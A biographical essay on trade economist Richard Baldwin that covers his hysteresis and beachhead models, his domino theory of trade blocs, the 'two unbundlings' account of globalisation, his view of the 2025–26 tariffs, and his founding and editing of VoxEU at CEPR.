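# Richard Baldwin: the career of a trade economist who came to write about AI

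## Education, Columbia and the White House, 1980–1991

Richard Baldwin is a trade economist who teaches at IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland. He studies why countries trade, how trade agreements spread, and what happens to factories and jobs when the costs of distance fall. According to IMD's *Richard Baldwin*, his 2019 book *The Globotics Upheaval* covers how digital technology affects globalisation and how AI automates service work. Writers on AI and employment read him because he treats globalisation and automation together. A bookkeeper can lose a task to software or to a cheaper bookkeeper abroad, and trade economists have spent decades studying how foreign competition affects the people who face it.

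Baldwin took a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1980 and a master's at the London School of Economics in 1981, according to a career summary published by RIETI, a Japanese government research institute. In the early 1980s he held a junior post at UNCTAD, the United Nations body in Geneva that works on trade and development in poorer countries. He was first interested in economic development and, according to IMD, turned to trade when he met Paul Krugman in 1982. Krugman supervised his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Baldwin finished in 1986, and the two later wrote half a dozen articles together.

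Krugman was one of a handful of economists who were rebuilding the theory of trade. The older theory, which goes back to David Ricardo in 1817, explained trade by differences between countries. Each country makes what it is relatively good at and buys the rest. In its textbook form, the theory assumed many small firms, identical goods and costs per unit that do not fall as output grows. It could explain the trade of wheat for cloth, but it did little to explain why France and Germany, with similar skills and wages, sell each other cars.

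The new theory added economies of scale and imperfect competition. If designing a car costs 1,000 and building each one costs 1, the average cost is 11 with 100 buyers and 2 with 1,000. Two identical countries can therefore gain by making different models and trading them, because each factory makes more cars of each model and buyers have a wider choice. But a market with large fixed costs has room for only a few firms, and it can matter a good deal which of them entered first.

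Baldwin's thesis, *Three essays in international trade and uncertainty* (1986), is 117 leaves long. *Hysteresis in Trade*, a draft he was circulating at MIT that July, contains a small model of a foreign firm that must pay once to enter a market. With Krugman he simulated international competition in 16K memory chips, then a standard computer component, and in 1987 they published a study of why the US trade deficit was lasting so long. They acknowledged the limits of this kind of work, writing in 1986 that existing models of industry could be made to resemble real industries only by "a Procrustean effort of model modification".

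### The beachhead argument

The hysteresis papers were a response to the dollar's rise and fall in the 1980s. By Baldwin's measure, which adjusts for wholesale prices, the dollar rose about 20 per cent in the 18 quarters up to early 1985 and lost almost as much in the next ten. A strong dollar makes foreign goods cheap for Americans, and US firms lost markets at home and abroad. Most economists expected them to win those markets back, after some delay, once the dollar came down, but many businessmen did not. Foreign firms had by then paid for distribution networks, research and reputations in America, and had no reason to leave.

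In *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks* (1986), Baldwin and Krugman examined whether the businessmen's pessimism made economic sense. They used the term "hysteresis" for an effect that persists after its cause has gone.

In an invented example, entering the American market costs a foreign firm 100, once, and capital costs 10 per cent a year. The firm will enter only if it expects to earn more than 10 a year. A strong dollar lets it earn 30, so it enters. When the dollar falls back to its earlier level, the firm's earnings drop to 5. It would not have entered for 5, but it stays because it cannot recover the 100 and 5 is better than nothing. Imports therefore remain higher than before, even though the exchange rate has returned to its original level.

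The formal version needs little more. Let E be the value of the dollar in the foreign firm's currency and Y(E) the firm's operating profit, which rises with E. Entering costs N. Staying in costs M each period, for advertising, servicing and the like, and M is smaller than N. Write V₁ for the expected value of future profits to a firm already in the market, V₀ for the same thing to a firm outside, and δ for the factor that discounts the future. There is then some exchange rate E₁ at which a firm outside is just indifferent about entering:

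Y(E₁) − N + δV₁ = δV₀

There is also a rate E₀ at which a firm inside is just indifferent about leaving:

Y(E₀) − M + δV₁ = δV₀

Subtracting one line from the other gives Y(E₁) − Y(E₀) = N − M. The right-hand side is positive and Y rises with E, so E₁ must be higher than E₀. A firm therefore needs a stronger dollar to enter the market than to stay in it. Between the two rates no firm enters or leaves, so the level of imports depends on what happened earlier. With a mere lag, imports would drift back to their old level if the dollar returned to its old value and stayed there, but here they never do.

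Baldwin and Krugman argued that only large movements of the dollar have lasting effects, even in an economy with hundreds of industries, where some foreign firm might always seem about to enter and another about to leave. They ranked industries by how competitive foreign producers are in each. Foreign firms are present in every industry up to a marginal one. Even that industry has a gap between the exchange rate at which foreign firms enter and the rate at which they leave, so there is a band of exchange rates within which no firms enter or leave any industry. If the dollar rises above that band, foreign firms enter more industries and stay there when the dollar returns. An econometrician would see a stable relation between imports and the exchange rate for years and then an abrupt break.

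Finally, they considered how the dollar itself would respond. One bad episode cannot leave a country with a bigger trade deficit forever, so the exchange rate must eventually adjust. Suppose a large inflow of foreign capital drives up the dollar, and foreign firms enter the American market as a result. When the inflow ends, the country imports more than before at any given exchange rate. The dollar must then settle below its original level, low enough to balance trade but not low enough to recover the lost markets. They concluded that if the early 1980s were a shock large enough to have this effect, the dollar would fluctuate around a persistently lower level than in the 1970s.

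Much depends on what firms expect, and the papers make two extreme assumptions about this. In the model with Krugman, the exchange rate is drawn at random each period, so a strong dollar today doesn't help firms predict tomorrow's rate. Baldwin and Krugman conceded that real exchange rates behave almost the opposite way from month to month, and asked readers to think of each period as a long one. They also made capital flows random, an assumption they introduced as "the awful part". Baldwin's own fuller treatment, *Hysteresis in Import Prices*, published in the *American Economic Review* in September 1988, instead assumes that firms foresee the whole path of the dollar.

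In the invented example, a firm with foresight also considers how long the high yield will last. If it knows that the yield of 30 will last two years and then drop to 5 for good, the whole stream is worth about 93 today, less than the 100 it costs to enter, so the firm stays out. If it knows that the yield of 30 will last three years, the stream is worth about 112 and the firm enters. Baldwin defined a large shock as one that causes entry or exit, so a shock can be large because the dollar moves very far or because it stays there very long. He held that the result did not depend on perfect foresight, and pointed to work by the economist Avinash Dixit that obtained it with a dollar that moves at random.

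The 1988 article also added prices and domestic competitors to the analysis, and gave the idea its military name, the beachhead effect. When more foreign sellers have entered the market, each has less power over its price, so profit margins shrink and import prices stay lower after the dollar has come back down.

### Testing it

Baldwin tested that prediction about prices because he could not count the foreign products on sale in each American industry. Such data existed for only a few industries, such as cars. He estimated how US import prices, excluding oil, had followed foreign producers' costs between 1975 and early 1987, and checked whether the relationship had shifted.

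Baldwin tested four possible dates for a break in the behaviour of import prices, from the third quarter of 1980 to the first quarter of 1983. When he measured costs by wholesale prices, import prices were significantly lower after every date, by roughly 7 to 17 per cent at given costs. He found the same pattern using consumer prices, but with unit labour costs the shift was statistically significant in only 2 of 16 cases. The wholesale-price results favoured a break while the dollar was still rising, as the beachhead explanation requires, over one at the dollar's peak in 1985. Results using the other two measures did not settle the timing.

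Baldwin found little support for a further prediction, that the total quantity of imports would become more sensitive to price. He suggested that most of the newcomers might be selling standardised goods, for which the theory predicts no such change. That is possible, but he proposed it after seeing the result. He also acknowledged a larger weakness, that the tests had little power to tell his explanation from others and the breaks might have had causes "totally unrelated to the beachhead model".

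A companion paper from January 1988, *Some Empirical Evidence on Hysteresis in Aggregate US Import Prices*, compared the beachhead model with a rival in which foreign firms run into bottlenecks in their marketing capacity. The data broadly fitted both models, but neither explained all the evidence alone. In further support, Charles Bean used a modified beachhead model and found that the overvalued pound of 1978–81 had lasting effects on British exports. Together, these findings are good evidence that American import pricing changed in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that sunk entry costs were the reason.

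If the argument is right, it matters for policy. Baldwin and Lyons (1989) pointed out in *Exchange Rate Hysteresis* that one could object to the dollar's wild swings in the 1980s without wanting governments to fix exchange rates again, because swings that large may do damage that the milder ones of the 1970s did not.

### Columbia and the Council of Economic Advisers

Baldwin wrote most of this at Columbia University's business school in New York, where he was assistant professor from 1986 to 1989 and associate professor from 1989 to 1991. His other papers from those years dealt with industries that governments were quarrelling over. A 1988 paper examined industrial policy and competition in wide-bodied jets, and a 1990 paper examined the semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan.

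In 1990 Baldwin took leave from Columbia to spend a year in George H. W. Bush's White House as a senior staff economist at the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), according to the World Economic Forum's *Richard Baldwin*. Martin Feldstein, who chaired the Council under Ronald Reagan, writes in his reflections on it that it has a chairman and two members, with about ten senior staff economists under them, generally professors on leave for a year or two. Each economist covers a field, supplies the analysis behind the Council's advice and helps with its annual report. The law requires almost nothing else of the Council, and its influence otherwise depends on how far it can be "useful and relevant to the President", in the words of the Economic Report of the President (2016).

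Baldwin's field was trade. RIETI lists him as a "trade negotiator" for the year, but the other biographies describe him as following the talks. That fits the job better, because the CEA advises while the Office of the US Trade Representative negotiates.

The biggest issue he worked on was the Uruguay Round, the eighth round of world trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Earlier rounds had helped cut the industrial countries' average tariff on manufactured goods from over 40 per cent in 1947 to about 5 per cent. This one was meant to extend common rules to services, intellectual property and foreign investment, and to bring farming and textiles more fully under them. The talks went badly for much of his time there, and broke down over agriculture in December 1990. They had resumed by May 1991, when the U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Economic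 Review* (1991) reported on them. Governments did not complete the round until 1994, well after he had left.

The Council made its case for the round in *Trade Liberalization and Economic Growth*, the trade chapter of the 1991 Economic Report of the President. It estimated that a successful round would leave US national product 3 per cent higher in 2000 than it would otherwise have been, a gain of $1.1 trillion over ten years. Most such estimates counted only the gain from using existing resources better, but this one added the growth that open markets might bring by encouraging innovation. The Council described that growth as harder to quantify, so the figure deserves some caution. The Council also argued that freer trade raises investment, citing Spain, where investment grew 14 per cent a year in the two years after the country joined the European Community. Baldwin had covered similar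 ground in 1989 in *The Growth Effects of 1992*, about Europe's single market. The similarity suggests that he may have drafted the passage, but the report is the Council's and does not establish that he did, or that the passage changed anyone's mind.

The second file became the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which joined the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. When Baldwin arrived, it was still a plan for a US-Mexico deal alongside the existing US-Canada one. The US government was also proposing the Enterprise for the Americas Initiative, which envisioned free trade across the hemisphere. Baldwin's domino theory of regionalism, published in 1993, is about how one such trade bloc leads to another.

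Baldwin also worked on two matters involving Japan, according to a biography reproduced by LittleSis, a database of people in business and government. The first was the Structural Impediments Initiative, a set of talks between the United States and Japan about domestic practices, such as Japan's system of shops and wholesalers, that each government blamed for the trade imbalance. The second was the renewal of the 1986 semiconductor agreement, under which Japan was to stop its chip makers selling abroad at unfairly low prices and to open its own market to foreign chips. The two governments had a new agreement by October 1991.

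The Council's Economic Report of the President criticized "managed trade", in which governments settle prices or market shares between them, and warned that it often ends in cartels. It cited an estimate that limits on Japanese cars had cost American consumers $5.8 billion in 1984 and brought American car makers only $2.6 billion. Meanwhile, the administration was renewing an agreement on chips that included a good deal of managed trade, which put the Council's economists in an awkward position. Baldwin's advice on this is not on the public record. He left Washington and Columbia in 1991 for a professorship at the Graduate Institute in Geneva.

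## Geneva research on trade blocs and offshored production

Baldwin taught international economics at the Graduate Institute in Geneva from 1991 to 2023. He was a visiting professor at MIT in 2003 and at Oxford from 2012 to 2015. With Charles Wyplosz he wrote *The Economics of European Integration*, a textbook now in its seventh edition. Universities in Turku, St. Gallen and Lima gave him honorary doctorates, and the International Economic Association made him a Schumpeter-Haberler Distinguished Fellow in 2021. He is known mostly for his research in Geneva on why trade blocs grow and why manufacturing moved from rich countries to a handful of poorer ones.

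### The domino theory

In the early 1990s the Uruguay Round, which Baldwin had followed at the CEA, had stalled on farming and services. Meanwhile more than a dozen countries wanted to join the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union (EU). Membership would have opened their farm and service markets much further than any proposal in the round. In *A Domino Theory of Regionalism*, Baldwin (1993) asked why governments would open their markets to a bloc when they refused to open them to the world. Some applicants may have wanted EC subsidies, but Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland would have paid in more than they received.

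Baldwin disagreed with the "GATT-is-dead" school, his name for the many observers who had concluded that worldwide talks were too cumbersome for modern trade problems. He replied that GATT rounds had always been long, slow and difficult. He traced the rush into trade blocs to two events that had little to do with the GATT. In 1985 the EC's leaders decided to create a single market by 1992, mainly to revive the drive towards political and monetary union. In 1990 the United States and Mexico announced that they would seek a free trade agreement, largely to keep Mexico stable and lock in its reforms. Baldwin doubted that the United States saw the deal as a substitute for a world agreement, because Mexico's economy was smaller than that of the Los Angeles basin.

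Each event then set off a chain reaction. The single market made it cheaper for a French firm to sell in Germany, but not for a Swedish one. Swedish exporters expected to lose sales and profits, so they pressed their government to act. Many labour unions outside the EC also pressed for action, because firms might move their factories inside it. Austria decided to apply in 1989 and Sweden in 1991. Finland and Norway sold a great deal to Sweden and now stood to lose sales there too, so both asked to join in 1992. Switzerland also applied that year. In the Americas, Canada already had an agreement with the United States, but it insisted on a seat at the US-Mexican talks.

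Baldwin used sunk costs, which were also central to his hysteresis papers, to explain why exporters lobby harder to avoid a loss than to win a gain. When a firm gains access to a new market, rivals soon enter too, so the extra profit does not last and is hardly worth lobbying for. An established exporter earns a return on money it has already spent and cannot recover. If a new trade bloc threatens half of that return, the exporter will stay in business and pay up to that half for lobbying that gets its country into the bloc.

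In Baldwin's model, a government joins the bloc if

(1 − a)k(Π₁ − Π₀) + a(W₁ − W₀) ≥ R

Here Π₁ is a typical manufacturer's operating profit if the country is a member, and Π₀ is its profit if not. The k such firms lobby together. W₁ and W₀ are the country's welfare inside and outside the bloc, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to welfare relative to industry donations. R is the political support the government keeps by staying out, which comes from people who oppose membership on non-economic grounds. The left-hand side rises with the number of members, because each new member adds a market where firms inside the bloc have the advantage. R varies from country to country.

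To illustrate the feedback with invented numbers, suppose the gain on the left-hand side equals the number of members, the bloc has 12, and four outsiders have an R of 13, 14, 15 and 20. At first nobody joins. Then the members integrate more closely, which raises the gain by one point to 13. The first outsider joins, which raises the gain to 14, so the second joins, and then the third. The gain is now 16, and the fourth outsider stays out. The shock alone would have added one member, and the feedback added two more.

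Baldwin listed his model's simplifications. He assumed that the bloc accepts any country that applies, which he conceded did "quite a bit of violence" to EC politics. He also ignored farmers and other producers who would lose from membership. He modelled lobbies instead of voters because governments were keener on integration than their publics. Voters turned out to matter a good deal. The Swiss rejected a looser arrangement with the EC in a 1992 referendum, which effectively ended their government's bid for membership, and the Norwegians rejected membership in 1994. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995.

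The 1993 paper does not consider another explanation, the end of the Cold War, which removed a strong reason for neutral Austria, Finland and Sweden to stay out of the European Community. That probably mattered a lot in Finland, which had a long border with the Soviet Union. It explains Austria's application less well, because Austria applied in July 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell.

### Tests of the theory

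Baldwin suggested that the countries that join a bloc should be those that export heavily to it and have small home markets, since their firms have much to gain abroad and little to lose at home. In his 2026 column *From World War Trade to domino regionalism*, he named three later papers as the key empirical work. Scott Baier and Jeffrey Bergstrand showed in 2004 that two countries are more likely to have a trade agreement if they are close together, large and similar in size. Their account partly rivals Baldwin's, since it predicts many agreements without a domino effect. Peter Egger and Mario Larch tested for a domino effect in 2008 and found that existing agreements make other countries more likely to sign or join one, though the effect weakens with distance. In 2010 Maggie Chen and Sumit Joshi found that the agreements two countries already have with third countries affect their chances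 of signing one with each other.

There is fairly good evidence that one trade agreement leads to another, but weaker evidence that exporters' lobbying is the reason. Governments that copy their neighbours, or that respond to the same shock at the same time, would produce much the same pattern.

### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country, and China responded with export controls on inputs that advanced manufacturers need. Baldwin wrote two short books about the conflict. In the first, *The Great Trade Hack* (2025), which he summarised in a column called *New eBook*, he argues that the tariffs make emotional sense, as revenge for a perceived betrayal, but not economic sense. The United States buys more from abroad than it sells because Americans spend more than they produce. Tariffs do not fix that or protect the 90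 per cent of the middle class who work in services. Baldwin expected them to last anyway, because they let politicians blame foreigners and avoid the taxes that real help would require.

The United States accounts for less than 15 per cent of world trade, so Baldwin thought the outcome depended on other countries. Exporters who lose American customers try to sell elsewhere. Governments may respond by raising tariffs against the diverted goods, as Canada and the EU had already done with Chinese electric cars. He called this "cascading protection". But exporters may also lobby their own governments for trade agreements with other countries, which he called "domino liberalisation".

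This applies the 1993 theory loosely. Swedish exporters lobbied for their country to join the bloc that was hurting them. Exporters in 2025 had no such option with the United States, so they sought better access to other markets through new trade agreements. The original mechanism starts only once those agreements put exporters outside them at a disadvantage.

By the time of *World War Trade* (2026), Baldwin was more confident. In the column that presented the book, he wrote that countries with 75 per cent of world trade had held back from escalating and that trade agreements were now spreading "on autopilot". The EU had signed agreements with India and with Mercosur, a South American bloc, each covering more than $100 billion of trade. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed that middle-sized powers link the existing regional agreements. Baldwin liked the vision but doubted that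 anyone could lead such a varied group, and he argued that the domino effect made a leader unnecessary. He expected two hubs to emerge: the EU, whose internal trade is about a fifth of the world total, and the CPTPP, a trade agreement among 12 countries, most of them around the Pacific.

The agreements are real, but some of them began too early to be good evidence that the tariffs induced them. In 2025 Baldwin listed Britain's entry into the CPTPP among the agreements the tariffs were inducing, but Britain had joined in December 2024. The EU and Mercosur announced their deal that same month, before Trump returned to office, so the tariffs may well have sped up its completion but did not start it. Phillips and Baldwin (2026), in the podcast *World War Trade*, treat that deal, which had been delayed for years, as the trigger for the new wave of agreements.

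Links between the hubs are also weak so far. In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *World War Trade* (2026), the book concedes that the talks the EU opened in November 2025 with the CPTPP and with ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, produced no binding agreements. RCEP, a large Asian agreement that includes China, has not attracted the same wave of joiners. This can be consistent with the theory, because RCEP is shallow and outsiders lose less by staying out. But if only deep agreements draw in outsiders, a bloc's size matters less than Baldwin's language about its gravitational pull implies.

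Other developments would count against the theory more directly. American, Chinese and European blocs could raise tariffs against each other, a scenario Baldwin sketched in 2025 under the name "Fighting Trade Blocs". Or countries could lose sales to members of the new agreements for several years while their governments do nothing about it. In *Trade Policy in a Fragmented World*, a talk in Bangkok in May 2026, he described the spread of regional agreements as a fact and its continuation as a "conjecture".

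### The two unbundlings

Baldwin's other line of research concerns why globalisation, after making rich countries richer relative to the rest for well over a century, then did the opposite. The G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) produced 22 per cent of world income in 1820 and 67 per cent in 1988, according to *Trade and Industrialisation after Globalisation's 2nd Unbundling* (2011). By 2010 their share had fallen to 50 per cent.

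Baldwin separates three costs of distance: the cost of moving goods, including freight and tariffs; the cost of moving ideas, including know-how and the instructions that coordinate production; and the cost of moving people, which matters when work has to be done in person. For most of history all three were high, so villages made nearly everything they used.

Steam power cut the cost of moving goods from about 1820. Factories no longer had to be near their customers, and Baldwin calls this separation the first unbundling. Cheaper shipping concentrated factories rather than scattering them around the world. In *Globalisation*, a paper for Finland's Economic Council, Baldwin (2006) explained why, using ideas from Krugman's work on economic geography. Industry has to be everywhere when shipping is prohibitively expensive, and location hardly matters when shipping is free. In between, firms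 gain by clustering near customers and suppliers, and each arrival makes the cluster more attractive to the next. The clusters formed in Europe and North America. Their inventions stayed there because ideas were still expensive to move, and the income gap with the rest of the world widened.

Information technology made ideas easier to move, a change Baldwin later dated from about 1990. A manager in Nagoya could now coordinate a plant in China closely enough to make one part of a car there. Baldwin calls this the second unbundling, in which firms split a factory's work between countries. They did so to take advantage of lower wages. In 1985 Japanese wages were 40 times Chinese wages, and Shanghai was only a few days by sea from Japan's car factories. Firms that sent work abroad also sent their know-how, because the parts had to fit together.

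The 2006 paper drew on work by Princeton economists, including Gene Grossman and Alan Blinder, who had argued that countries were beginning to trade tasks as well as goods. Baldwin concluded that foreign competition would affect individual workers, in offices as well as factories, and that skill would not reliably protect them. One worker might lose out to a foreign worker while a colleague with the same education at the same firm benefited.

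In the 2011 paper he turned to poor countries. South Korea had spent decades building a whole industrial base at home, and dozens of other countries had tried to do the same and failed. After the second unbundling, a country could join a foreign supply chain instead. In an invented example, a farm worker produces 10 units a day, and a factory worker produces 1 unit for every 10,000 people in manufacturing, because suppliers and skills accumulate as the industry grows. With fewer than 100,000 factory workers, people do better on the farm and the industry shrinks. If factories can import parts that add 4 units to each worker's output, the threshold drops to 60,000. Baldwin's model works this way, and he concluded that industrialisation had become easier and faster, but also less meaningful as an achievement.

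Baldwin's example was cars. Malaysia tried to build the entire supply chain and did not become a major producer, while Thailand settled for a place in Japan's. The economist Tyler Cowen admired the paper but wished Baldwin had said more about how limited Thailand's progress had been, including compared with Malaysia's (*Sentences to ponder, on globalization's 2nd unbundling*, Marginal Revolution, 2012).

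### The Great Convergence and its critics

Baldwin brought this work together for general readers in *The Great Convergence* (2016). In the book's figures, today's rich nations' share of world income rose from 20 per cent in 1820 to almost 70 per cent in 1990. It has since fallen back to its 1900 level, according to the publisher's summary. A review by the Society of Professional Economists notes that eleven rising countries took 14 of the 17 percentage points that the G7 lost. In the 2011 paper's figures for manufacturing, the G7's share of world output fell from 65 per cent in 1990 to 47 per cent two decades later, while the share of six emerging economies, led by China, rose from 6 to 25 per cent.

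The most searching review of *The Great Convergence* came from Boris Begović of the University of Belgrade. Begović (2017) objected that Baldwin explains almost everything by the cost of moving things and leaves out institutions, education and political stability. Cheap shipping, for instance, does not explain the invention of the industrial revolution's machines. Begović also asked why offshored factories clustered in East Asia, central Europe and Mexico if information travels cheaply everywhere. Baldwin's answer is that managers and technicians still have to visit, so firms choose nearby countries. Begović replied that in that case all the offshoring to China should have come from Japan. That does not follow, since costly travel favours nearby countries without ruling out distant ones. Begović makes a stronger point about civil war, which keeps factories out of some African countries however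 cheap it is to travel there.

Poor countries cut tariffs and welcomed foreign investors at about the time that communication became cheap, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from technology and how much from policy. According to Begović, Baldwin argues that the technology changed the policy, because governments lowered tariffs and signed investment treaties once they saw that they could attract offshored factories. Begović was puzzled that deeply protectionist countries changed course so suddenly, and asked why they cut tariffs across the board when supply chains needed only cheap imported parts.

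China is hard to fit into Baldwin's explanation because it began opening to foreign investors in the late 1970s, a decade before his turning point, and its reforms to farming and state industry owed little to cheap telecommunications. It also accounts for most of the manufacturing share that the six emerging economies gained. In Baldwin's favour, the 2011 paper cites estimates that the overall cost of trading goods, including tariffs, barely changed after 1980, so cheaper trade in goods is a poor explanation for the reversal. But those estimates stop in 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization. Technology probably made offshoring possible, while policy did much to determine which countries got the factories. The G7's falling share doesn't show how much each contributed.

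Webster (2017), in a review of *The Great Convergence*, complained that Baldwin acknowledges the social costs, such as unemployment in the American Rust Belt, "only in passing". Baldwin did call for a new social contract to protect the people worst affected. He was less worried about a political backlash, a view that has aged badly. Governments had not returned to 1930s-style protectionism after the financial crisis, and he wrote that if that shock had not caused a return, "it is hard to see what would trigger it". Nine years later, in *The Great Trade Hack*, he described American protectionism as here to stay and traced its growth to 2008.

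Baldwin also forecast in *The Great Convergence* that the cost of moving people would fall next, as lifelike video links and remotely controlled robots let workers in poor countries do jobs in rich ones without leaving home. He expected this to transform both rich and poor societies.

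## VoxEU and the leadership of CEPR

While doing this research in Geneva, Baldwin also held a series of posts at the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), which Richard Portes founded in London in 1983. CEPR works on economic policy like a think tank but has no in-house researchers. Its fellows keep their jobs at universities and central banks and work together through its network. In CEPR's *Financial Statements* (2020), the trustees call it a "think-net" and a "producers' cooperative".

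CEPR's president chairs the committee that appoints the fellows, and a programme director leads each field, such as trade or labour economics, according to *Centre for Economic Policy Research*, a profile by EABCN, a network of business-cycle economists that CEPR manages. Fellows can present new papers at CEPR workshops and circulate them as CEPR Discussion Papers, often long before a journal prints them. CEPR published 1,053 of these papers in the year to September 2024, according to its *Annual Report & Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024).

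CEPR's money comes mainly from research projects, many of them for the British foreign ministry, and from the membership fees of central banks, companies and other institutions. Fellows often study the policies of these central banks, so it matters that CEPR takes no positions of its own and that its trustees do not review publications in advance.

Baldwin became a CEPR research fellow in 1988 and directed its international trade programme from 1991 to 2001. From 2000 to 2005 he was co-managing editor of *Economic Policy*, according to his EABCN biography. CEPR owns the journal jointly with institutes in Munich and Paris, and it publishes long articles by academic economists on current policy questions. According to CEPR's *Membership Brochure* (2023), the economists first had to present their articles to a panel that met twice a year.

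Baldwin was CEPR's policy director from 2006 and took charge of the whole organisation in January 2014, first as director and then, from 2016, as president. Biographies disagree about his time in charge, mostly because his title changed, and CEPR's brochures describe him as president for the whole period. Some sources say he left in 2019, but a University of Auckland biography gives June 2018, which must be right because Beatrice Weder di Mauro, an economist who later joined him at the Graduate Institute, became president in July 2018.

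The public record contains little about what he changed. In June 2017 CEPR helped to launch VoxDev, a site about economic policy in developing countries. CEPR's network grew from just over 800 economists in the early 2010s to more than 1,300, by the Geneva Graduate Institute's count, soon after he left. But it kept growing under Weder di Mauro, to 1,889 by September 2024, so the increase may owe little to either of them. CEPR opened its Brussels office and moved its headquarters to Paris after he left. His main contribution to CEPR was VoxEU, a website he started as policy director and edited until the end of 2025.

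### The design of VoxEU

Baldwin began work on VoxEU in 2006, believing that good economists took too little part in public debate. An early column on the site recalled that in the 1980s young economists such as Paul Krugman and Larry Summers had felt obliged to write policy articles, sit on government panels and send opinion pieces to the *Financial Times*, and that this work had even helped them get tenure at Harvard. The column complained that economists had much better tools by 2007, yet France had just held a presidential election in which the debate was still about whether to be for or against markets.

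In *What is VoxEU.org?* (2007), the column that opened the site on 12 June, Baldwin faulted the outlets then available to researchers. He wrote that reports and journal articles took an enormous amount of time to write, and the journals he named included *Economic Policy*, which he had recently spent five years editing. Newspapers and personal blogs were quicker, but they required a style that very few researchers wanted to write in. VoxEU offered researchers up to 1,500 words, about twice the length of a newspaper column, and let them use economic terms such as "price elasticity" without explaining them.

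Baldwin intended VoxEU for economists in governments, international organisations and universities, and for journalists who specialised in economics. Most of the public would get the research second-hand, if at all.

Baldwin modelled VoxEU on La Voce ("the voice"), an Italian site founded by the economist Tito Boeri, and took the name Vox from it. La Voce ran short opinion pieces for ordinary newspaper readers, but there were already plenty of blogs in English. Baldwin (2017) recalled in *Vox is ten years old this month* that he therefore aimed "upmarket", at something like an online version of the *Brookings Papers*, an American journal of economic policy.

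La Voce also became a partner. It shared its columns with VoxEU and with a French and a Spanish site so that the best pieces could appear in four languages, according to a project description published by EDGE Funders, a network of grant-makers. VoxEU later helped set up similar sites in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Latin America, among other places.

As editor-in-chief, Baldwin commissioned most columns directly and took only a few unsolicited ones, according to the site's own description, which appears in LittleSis' *VoxEU*. Economists who wanted to write had to send a few lines about their idea and the research behind it.

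CEPR wrote in its launch notice, which a trade-law blog reproduced in *Vox Economi* (2007), that everyone would read VoxEU because so many good economists wrote for it, and that they would write for it because so many influential people read it. Baldwin knew this kind of feedback loop from his research on why factories cluster. A new site has trouble starting the loop because it has neither authors nor readers, so he recruited 25 other founding contributors, including Olivier Blanchard, Esther Duflo and Barry Eichengreen.

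### The financial crisis and COVID-19

In *Lessons from 18 years of editing VoxEU*, Baldwin (2025) recalled that he had planned "a steady, daily fare of policy-relevant research". The credit markets seized up two months after VoxEU opened, and the site took on a second task, analysing the financial crisis. CEPR's 2023 brochure describes VoxEU as having started in the midst of the crisis, when the need for analysis was plain, which makes the timing sound more deliberate than it was.

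In August 2007 banks stopped lending to one another because they no longer trusted each other's accounts. Newspapers wrote vaguely of "liquidity problems", and most economists knew too little about the markets involved to explain events much better. From 13 August VoxEU ran columns by people who understood those markets and whose explanations were too long for an 800-word newspaper article. Stephen Cecchetti, a former research director at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explained, in question-and-answer form, what the Federal Reserve had just done and why. In November he began a four-part series on why financial crises keep happening and what central banks should do about them. Other contributors had set interest rates at the Bank of England or run Italy's securities regulator.

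Baldwin wrote that VoxEU "does well when economies do poorly". Its readership rose steadily for a year and then jumped in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. As the crisis spread through a collapse in world trade, readers came from further afield. The site's most popular column, in which Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared the slump with the Great Depression, has had more than a million views. The euro crisis of 2010 and the Brexit referendum brought more readers.

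The editors also began gathering columns into free electronic books. One, by Andrew Felton and Carmen Reinhart, collected what the site had published on the financial crisis between August 2007 and May 2008.

When COVID-19 reached Europe, Baldwin and Weder di Mauro used the same format but moved much faster, commissioning new chapters from economists while events were still unfolding. They published *Economics in the Time of COVID-19* on 6 March 2020, five days before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The book examined how far and how fast the economic damage would spread, and by what routes. *Mitigating the COVID Economic Crisis: Act Fast and Do Whatever It Takes* followed on 18 March. Its contributors agreed that governments should spend heavily and coordinate their efforts. Governments did spend heavily that spring, though they would very probably have done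 so without the book.

According to CEPR, readers downloaded 130,000 copies of VoxEU's books in the year to September 2020, compared with 75,000 in the previous three and a half years. The site's page views rose by 63 per cent, and it published 1,123 columns in 12 months, slightly more than in the 18 months before.

CEPR later turned this way of working into a series called Rapid Response Economics. The first book, on rebuilding Ukraine, appeared in April 2022 after as little as two weeks of work. Baldwin's book on the 2025 tariffs, *The Great Trade Hack*, came out in the same series.

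### Reach and influence

By its tenth anniversary in June 2017, VoxEU had published over 5,800 columns by almost 6,200 authors, 17 of them Nobel Prize winners. When Baldwin stepped down at the end of 2025, the totals were about 12,500 columns, 10,500 authors and 70 million views. The average was about 5,600 views per column, but the typical column must have had fewer, since a few very popular ones raise the average.

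VoxEU's *Vox is five years old this month* (2012) reports more than three million page views a month. Five years later, Baldwin put column views at 400,000 to 500,000 a month, so the earlier figure probably counted something else, such as automated traffic.

Views don't show whether a column changed a policy, only how many people opened it. Baldwin admitted in 2017 that the effect was hard to quantify. He pointed to more than 12,000 citations in academic work, about two per column, and to conversations with policymakers and their staff, who commonly used the site to find recent research, but he did not name a decision that a column had changed. Weder di Mauro, in *Thank you, Richard Baldwin*, called VoxEU one of the most influential innovations in the economics community, but she was writing a farewell and was president of CEPR, which owns the site.

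There is some evidence that VoxEU, the site Baldwin built, influenced *Economic Policy*, the journal whose slowness he had complained about in 2007. In 2024 the journal's owners decided to commission every paper, put a single managing editor in charge, and publish only online, releasing each paper as soon as it is ready. The journal now works rather more like VoxEU, though CEPR explained the changes as a way to make it more relevant to policy and did not mention the site.

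Editors choose the columns, and the drawback of publishing so quickly is that no outside referees check them first. This matters less when a column summarises a paper that referees have examined or soon will. In a crisis there is often no such paper, so readers have to rely on the author's reputation and the editor's judgement. Commissioning also probably favours economists the editor already knows.

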